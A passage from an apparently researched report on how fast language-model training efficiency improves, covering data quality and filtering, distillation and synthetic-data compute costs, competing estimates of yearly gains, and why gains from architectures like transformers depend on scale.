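Another approach changes what the model predicts. Most language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so each pass over the same text gives it different tokens to predict. Ni, Liu and colleagues found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when distinct data was scarce and training ran for many epochs. But diffusion models need more compute. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites an estimate that they may need up to 16 times as much as autoregressive models when training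 for a single epoch.

The advantage may have little to do with diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do as well with dropout and weight decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) added random masking to autoregressive models that already had strong weight decay, and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct data.

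### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Millidge argues that most "algorithmic" progress is really data progress, by which he means better data more than larger amounts of it. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to data, since Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions, and Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. The comparison is only suggestive, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger, and training on more tokens takes more compute.

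Millidge proposed a cleaner test: train an old and a new architecture on an old and a new dataset with equal compute. Patel and Han ran a test of this kind in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in optimizer, learning rate schedule and network details. The collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

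The researchers trained one model on each combination of recipe and collection, using 3.16e18 FLOP each time. To see how scores changed with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. They looked for the best model size at each budget and used the same tokenizer throughout. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less compute the newer versions needed to match the 2019 score.

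| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 1e19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

If the separate gains multiplied, the total would be a factor of 44, or 1.87 per year. The measured joint gain is about a third of that factor of 44. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a simple model in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise. Gains can add in points without multiplying in compute, because the amount of compute that one point is worth changes along the curve.

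Loss would have been a less noisy measure, but losses on different collections are not comparable. Repetitive boilerplate, for example, is easy to predict, so a model trained on it would have a low loss on similar text without being good at much. Measuring every model's loss on the same text would instead favor whichever collection most resembles that text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data can also change how loss relates to task performance.

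Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. Their largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. They tuned mainly the learning rate, so the error bars understate the uncertainty in the gains from better recipes. Benchmarks for coding or problem-solving would probably reward different data. The experiment also could not measure the value of innovations that mainly help by making very large runs possible. Most of the data collections were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so the result does not cover new sources, expert-written text or synthetic data.

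### Filtering for larger models

Patel and Han also suspect that better data helps large models less than small ones. A small model has limited capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less of it for good text. A large model has enough capacity for both, and filtering leaves it with fewer distinct tokens to train on.

DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. By the 2023 formula, a training run of 15 trillion tokens, which would go through the dataset about four times, would help as much as 14 trillion fresh tokens. A run of 100 trillion tokens would go through it 26 times and help only as much as about 50 trillion fresh tokens.

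In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, then trained models for many epochs on each version and on the unfiltered text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped a model of that size.

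One extrapolation suggests that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens could outperform training on text selected by one common filter at about 1e30 FLOP. That is roughly 26,000 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. For now, developers gain from filtering, though the best filter is less strict when more compute is available. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that a developer should keep the best 3% of the text at 1e20 FLOP and the best 30% at 1e23 FLOP.

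### Fit to the tests

That paper also measured how much a model benefits when its training data resembles the tests. The researchers converted web documents and practice questions from ten benchmarks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and identified the documents closest to any question. They then trained a classifier to find similar documents in the whole collection. In more than 500 training runs of 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP, training on the selected documents gave a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data.

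Some of this gain was specific to the tests, since models trained this way did best on the chosen benchmarks but had narrower abilities. When the researchers selected documents to match 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, so better selection also produced some general improvement.

The fit between training data and benchmark affects the results of Patel and Han too. In their experiment, training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, code, legal opinions and patents, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. They suggest that such text does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a benchmark of legal or programming questions.

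Millidge compares recent progress to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. In his view, developers have increasingly trained models for the kinds of questions in benchmarks. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If he is right, part of the factor of 12 reflects preparation for this kind of test, and the experiment cannot show how much.

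### A gap that is not evidence for data

A reader who reposted Millidge's essay cited Gundlach and colleagues in support of it, but later withdrew that interpretation. Gundlach and colleagues had traced a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to specific changes in algorithms. An earlier estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 3.2 unexplained. Data may account for that factor, but these figures alone don't show that it does.

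One of the paper's co-authors replied that the paper makes no such claim. It lists data selection as one possible explanation, along with better tokenizers and many small innovations that the experiments did not cover. The gap also doesn't show that data contributed at most a factor of 3.2, because both totals are based on loss, which can fail to reflect much of what better data does for performance on tasks. The co-author concluded that many specific changes have produced many specific differences in capability, and that it is hard to count them in the same units.

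### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Much of the data developers now use comes from other models, which makes gains in efficiency harder to measure. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to every possible next token. This gives the student more information per token than the text alone, which shows only the token that followed.

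Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of about 33 times. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. If BERT's compute were divided among ten such smaller models, each would account for 13%, and the gain would be about 8 times.

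Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count the full cost, which is approximately

C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's text and train the teacher. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. The terms are then 0.6e21, 1.4e21 and 5.9e21 FLOP, so the total is 13 times the compute used to train the student alone.

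"Distillation Scaling Laws" tested distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When the teacher's training was counted, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. A better teacher did not always help, because a student can fail to learn from a teacher that is much more capable than it is.

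Forecasters can reasonably leave out the teacher's training when estimating what a newcomer with access to a strong model can build, but not when estimating general progress in algorithms.

### Synthetic data

A model can also write new training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of synthetic text in more than 1,000 training runs, using models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training only on web pages that a model had rewritten was no faster than training on the original pages, and training only on textbooks that a model had written was worse. But when the training budget was large, a mix of one third rewritten and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as natural text alone.

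Their formulas include the size of the trained model and its training tokens, but not the compute used to write the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add this cost:

C = 6·N·D + 4·N_r·s·D

N_r is the size of the rewriting model and s is the share of training tokens that are rewritten. The 4 covers two operations per parameter to read each original token and two to write its replacement. Kang and colleagues used a rewriter with 7 billion parameters. If that rewriter produces a third of the training text for a 1-billion-parameter model, total compute per training token rises by a factor of 2.6, and a 5- to 10-fold gain shrinks to about 2- to 4-fold. The extra compute matters less if several models train on the same rewritten text or if the trained model is larger.

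With this compute included, the best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 1e18 × 3 FLOP to 32% at 1e22. A model trained with that 32% share at 1e22 had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte on a broad set of texts, compared with 1.061 for one trained only on natural text. The rewriter had a lower loss overall, 0.972, but the new model beat it on 10 of 16 sources. A rewriter's ability is therefore not a strict upper limit for the models that learn from it.

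The budget of 1e22 FLOP excludes the rewriter's training, which took about 1.1e23 FLOP. The rewriter had also learned from better math and code than the natural text contained, and some of what it learned carried over into its rewrites. For math and code, the best share of rewritten text reached 100%.

Roberts and colleagues removed that advantage in a second experiment. They started with only 5 billion natural tokens and trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on those tokens. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, training on a mix of natural and rewritten text beat training on the natural text alone for any number of epochs. Patel and Han had asked whether rewriting a small, good dataset works better than repeating it, and at this scale it does.

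### What laboratories spend on data

There are no good statistics on spending on data. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put it above $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies spending the vast majority. That would be about $2 billion each on average. Millidge put the revenue of two large suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

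Compute costs much more than data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.3 billion covered everything else, including salaries, marketing and any data it bought. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it went to training, research and internal use.

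Patel and Han suggest comparing what laboratories spend on data, compute and researchers to see how much they value each. Payments to suppliers would understate spending on data, because laboratories also filter and rewrite data themselves, and the cost of that work is recorded under compute and salaries. Much of the purchased data also consists of expert answers and reinforcement learning environments, so spending on it is little evidence of the value of better pre-training text.

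## How fast training efficiency has improved

Controlled comparisons like Patel and Han's are rare, and they use very small models. Most estimates of training efficiency gains come from records of existing models. Researchers either fix a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it, or fit a formula in which training becomes more efficient over time. Both methods give a yearly gain. A gain of 3 means that the same performance takes a third of the training compute one year later. Some studies instead report a halving time of T months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 2^(12/T).

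### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

In a 2020 study, Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to train a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They re-implemented 15 public models and found that this compute fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out that the estimated pace of progress depends heavily on the chosen performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with slightly more compute than a newer one, so the newer method appears to save little. The old method may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes the saving look enormous. Switching between easy and hard targets changed the estimate by about a factor of ten.

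Aaron Scher used the same approach for language models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. At each score threshold, he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. These are some of the results:

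| Score threshold | Models that set a compute record | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |

The median across all thresholds was 16. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most was 57, which he rounded to 60.

The line for threshold 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that the field did not make an order of magnitude of progress in a week. A commenter suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for his high overall figure. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

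Errors in the compute estimates are harder to deal with. The method finds the lowest compute at each threshold, so a model whose compute Epoch AI underestimated is likely to set a false record. Early versions of the analysis gave gains as high as 200 because of a few such errors, which Scher corrected by hand.

He also compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released about 7.5 months later. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which implies that training efficiency improved at least 40-fold per year. However, the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and running it on the benchmarks cost more. Some of the reduction in training compute therefore depended on using more compute at answer time.

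### Adding the date to the loss formula

The statistical approach uses every model in a dataset, including those that didn't set a record. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu used more than 100 image classifiers to fit a formula with terms for compute, data and date. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

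Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more effective over time:

N_eff = N·e^(a·t)

D_eff = D·e^(b·t)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency for parameters and data. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

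L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−αa·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−βb·t)

With N and D held fixed, both reducible terms shrink by a constant percentage each year. The fit produces the exponents α and β along with the rates of shrinkage, αa and βb, and dividing one by the other gives a and b. Compute is 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b:

Yearly gain = e^(a+b)

Halving time in years = ln 2/(a+b)

Suppose the fit gives β = 0.04 and the data term shrinks at a rate of 0.03 per year. Then b = 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If a = 0.24, then a + b = 0.99, so the yearly gain is a factor of 2.7 and the halving time is 8.4 months.

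That halving time is also the central estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on two standard text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year.

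This interval assumes that the chosen version of the formula is correct. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median halving time hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain each year. They also checked whether progress had sped up or slowed down and found no strong evidence of a large change, though they could have missed a modest one with their data.

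The rates a and b cover better data as well as better algorithms, and the formula cannot tell the two apart.

### Estimates from capability scores

Loss on WikiText says little about recent models, so later studies replaced it with benchmark results. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scores behind the ECI, on their original scale, where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that

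C = k·ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is now the quality of the training recipe. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Comparing models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families gave an average k of 0.168. Models in each family share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. With that value of k, the b of leading models rose by 0.297 per year, which means training efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

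A lower k means that compute does less for capability, so better recipes must account for more of the observed progress. Llama 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which implies a yearly gain of 4, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a gain of 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and their estimate of k depends on 12 models.

They also tried other methods on the same scores. Fitting compute and date together gave a gain of 20. Fixing a capability level and tracking the least compute needed to reach it, as Scher did, gave a median of 10. Estimating k from all models at once gave only 2.7, which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so a fit that ignores the recipe attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute.

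Whitfill and colleagues worked from METR's time horizon and took the contribution of methods to be what remains after subtracting compute:

g_A = g_Y/ε − g_C

Here g_A, g_Y and g_C are the growth rates of efficiency, the time horizon and training compute, in natural logarithms per year. They estimated ε, the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute, at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If the horizon doubles every seven months (g_Y = 1.19) and compute grows fourfold a year (g_C = 1.39), then g_A = 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, which means efficiency grows 3.4-fold a year. Their own estimate, from more exact growth rates, was 3.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.35, the result in this example would more than double, to 7.5-fold.

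Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress. Counting all training compute, his best guess was a gain of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he said the guess might change from one day to the next. The essay also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, which works out to a lower gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

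| Source | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (vision) | Fixed performance | 1.7 | not available |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Formula with date | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Formula with date | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Slope from model families | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
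| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Fixed performance | 10 | 2 to 400 (across levels) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute and date fitted together | 20 | 7 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Scher | Fixed performance | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (across thresholds) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgment | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% range) |

Epoch AI's essay gives a wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5 to 64, based on a recalculation with updated data. The differences between the central estimates also compound. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 27, while a tenfold yearly gain cuts it by a factor of 1,000.

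### Why the estimates disagree

Every method needs models with a known release date, training compute and performance, but developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute. A single missing model can change a trend. For example, Scher's analysis leaves out OpenAI's o1 because there is no good estimate of its training compute. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, it would have replaced Grok 3 as the first model on the trend line for threshold 45 and made the line less steep.

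Developers scaled up compute while they improved their methods, so a statistical fit can shift credit for progress from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. This is why modest changes to the formula affect the result so much. The formulas in these studies also assume that a better training recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict this.

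The studies treat post-training differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately excluded it. The later studies scored finished models, so their results include some of its benefits, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Scher thinks this matters little for his dataset, because post-training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models. That is less true of recent reasoning models such as Grok 4. Epoch AI's essay lists only one yearly rate for post-training alone, an informal figure of 3× from Anthropic. Multiplied by a gain of about 3× from pre-training, this would give 9×, close to Anson Ho's guess, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for its number.

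Benchmarks can exaggerate progress too, because developers train for the tests that customers and journalists watch. The index Scher used includes tasks in which a model operates software tools, and almost no developers trained for such tasks in 2023. Older models may therefore look worse on the index than they did at the tasks people used them for at the time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks for which major developers had reported results with benchmarks for which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But at their average k, 0.12 units is equivalent to a factor of two in compute, so the test rules out a very large distortion but not a smaller one that would still matter.

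### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

The formula in the 2024 study gives every developer the same efficiency at any given date, but some have much better methods than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how such differences can bias the estimated rate of improvement.

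He simplified the loss formula by dropping the irreducible loss and the parameter term, then took logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − βb·t − β·ε

In this formula, ε measures how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that date, and b is again the yearly growth in data efficiency. Researchers can observe L, D and t but not ε. This is a problem only if ε is related to the size of the dataset, which it probably is, because laboratories test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to use.

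Suppose that laboratories with better methods also use more data. Their losses are lower for both reasons, but the fit accounts only for the data, so it attributes the whole difference to data and overestimates β. Because datasets have grown over the years, the fit also attributes too much of the improvement over time to data and too little to the date. It therefore underestimates b, the rate of progress.

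The bias reverses if laboratories with better methods use less data. Whitfill gives the example of a company whose methods are so good that it can release the leading model without a huge dataset, while a competitor makes up for weaker methods with scale. In that case, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates the rate of progress.

He simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% per year. The fit returned 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

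One piece of evidence suggests the published rate is too high. The 2024 study estimated β at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. The rate b is the yearly shrinkage of the data term divided by β, so the experimental value would make b about one-ninth as large. In the earlier example, b would fall from 0.75 to 0.08, and data efficiency would grow by 8% a year instead of more than doubling.

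Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there are other explanations for the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the models in their dataset. Their preferred formula also leaves out the irreducible loss E, which makes the estimated exponents too small. But this would shrink the estimated effects of both date and data, so the ratio between them might hardly change. When Ho and colleagues included E in their checks, it made no practical difference to the halving time. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the bias, but the bias remains a problem for almost any estimate based on existing models.

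Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within model families, which avoids part of the problem because every model in a family uses the same recipe. But the estimate then depends on very few models. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign methods and compute deliberately, or data from cases where a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

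Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress that the studies often mix. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the increase in the best models' capability that comes from better methods, for a given amount of compute.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure and probably faster. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that its performance is achievable, and they can train smaller models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Scher therefore included distilled models in his analysis. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's own training run. Including distilled models lowered their estimate slightly, from 6 to 5, but developers often do not disclose which models they distilled.

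Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that, with training compute held constant, better recipes would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 reflects the same uncertainty about k.

Catch-up can also be fast because the leading model was trained inefficiently. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. The commenter on Scher's post proposed estimating catch-up to the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models separately from catch-up to models like Grok and Llama, which many people think used a lot of compute to make up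 for inefficient methods.

The distinction between catch-up and frontier progress matters for laws that apply only to training runs above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites efficiency gains of 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that such thresholds would have to keep falling. A dangerous capability would take a tenth of the original compute after about 25 months at the low end of that range, and after less than 7 months at the high end. The catch-up rate applies here because a smaller developer could use existing models to help train its own. A forecast of how good the best models will become depends on the frontier rate.

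### Falling prices

The price of using AI has also dropped quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This does not measure training efficiency, because the cost of an answer depends on the model's size, the number of tokens it generates, the price of chips and the provider's profit margin, and does not directly include the compute used in training.

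In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much of the fall in price was due to better methods. According to Scher, they found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. They then looked only at open models, which any provider can run, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. On GPQA Diamond, this left a fall of 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports.

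Prices per token can be especially misleading, because a newer model may cost about as much per token as an older one but write many more tokens, as Qwen3 did. Scher calculated that the price per token at a fixed score fell by a median factor of 37 a year, much faster than the cost of completing the benchmarks did.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by using more compute to train it, either through distillation or by training a small model on more data than the Chinchilla optimum. This makes training less efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

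The adjusted price trend is close to the threefold estimates for training, but researchers disagree about what the similarity means. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as agreement between two kinds of evidence. It gives half the weight to the price estimate and half to three estimates from training, for a combined yearly gain of 2.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the similar numbers describe different processes, and that prices have fallen mostly because better frontier models are distilled into smaller ones. The second view better fits how distillation works, because a distilled model can make an existing capability much cheaper to use without reducing the compute needed to train the next frontier model.

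## Why the gain from an algorithm depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new architectures at a range of sizes. The gain from most of the changes they studied was roughly constant across sizes, but the gain from the largest one, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, depended on scale. Most estimates of training efficiency treat a better algorithm as a constant multiplier on compute, which assumes that a method that halves the compute needed in a small test will also halve it for a frontier model.

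### From a constant to a function

Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain of a new method when the new model uses C FLOP. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as a power of compute under both methods:

Old method: L − E = a·C^(−p)

New method: L − E = b·C^(−q)

To match a new model trained with compute C, a developer using the old method needs compute C′ such that a·C′^(−p) = b·C^(−q). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

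f(C) = (a/b)^(1/p)·C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents p and q are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for LSTMs, and b = 74.9 and q = 0.089 for 2017-style transformers. With these values, f(C) is about 7.7e-5·C^0.328, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.1.

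| Compute used by the transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 6.5e15 | 6.5 |
| 1e17 | 2.9e18 | 29 |
| 1e19 | 1.3e21 | 133 |
| 1e21 | 6.0e23 | 604 |
| 1e23 | 2.7e26 | 2,740 |

Only the first rows are near the scale of the experiments. The rest assume that both power laws continue unchanged.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

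| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | Rescales the numbers passing through the network | After each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Updates the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding | Keeps track of token order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms each unit's output | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
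| Type of normalization | Rescales the numbers, by a simpler formula | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning rate schedule | Changes the size of updates during training | Several common schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, but some matter for other reasons. RMSNorm, for example, makes training more stable, which a count of operations does not measure.

The gains also shrink when changes are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once (activation function, normalization, positional encoding and schedule), the separate results predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the full step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the measured gains to 2.7 and 5.9, still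 below the predictions.

Their explanation is that the components of a modern model suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much the engine contributed to the car's improvement. In Patel and Han's experiment, the joint gain from data and recipes was likewise smaller than the product of the separate gains.

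### Where the curves diverge

To see whether these gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters, and 2017-style and modern transformers with up to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

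The modern transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.093, close to the older transformer's 0.089, so the improvements made after 2017 barely changed the exponent. Training with SGD instead of AdamW also had little effect on it. The LSTM's exponent was much lower, at 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, compared with an earlier estimate of 60 times by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

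### The growing cost of Kaplan's allocation

The second scale-dependent improvement was a better split of compute between parameters and training tokens, with no change to the network's architecture. Kaplan's allocation rule favored parameters too strongly, and the imbalance grew with the compute budget. At 1.3e22 FLOP, the rule gives 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion training tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste without training any models. Assuming that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, they worked out the loss that Kaplan's rule would produce for a given budget, then found the smallest budget that could reach the same loss with the best allocation. The gain is the original budget divided by the smaller one. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.1 at 1e18 FLOP, 1.2 at 1e20, 3.7 at 1.3e22 and 7 at 1e23. The two rules nearly agree at the scales Kaplan and colleagues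 tested, which helps explain why the mistake was hard to notice.

The calculation uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. With the refitted constants, the gain at 1.3e22 FLOP falls from 3.7 to about 2.4. It is also uncertain how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the results for a training run of 1.3e22 FLOP, their estimate of the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, they used the logarithm of each change's gain to calculate its share of the total.

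| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's allocation of compute between model size and data, account for 88% of the total gain. Their combined gain, a factor of about 1,300, comes from comparing the LSTM with a transformer whose compute is well allocated. A lower estimate for the gain from Chinchilla's allocation would therefore raise the estimate for the transformer and leave the total unchanged.

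A factor of 3,360 over 11 years is 2.1-fold a year. This factor is about half the 6,930 in the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues, so the unexplained gap to the 22,000 of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is now a factor of 6.5. An error in the extrapolated slopes or the improvements left out of the experiments could explain the gap.

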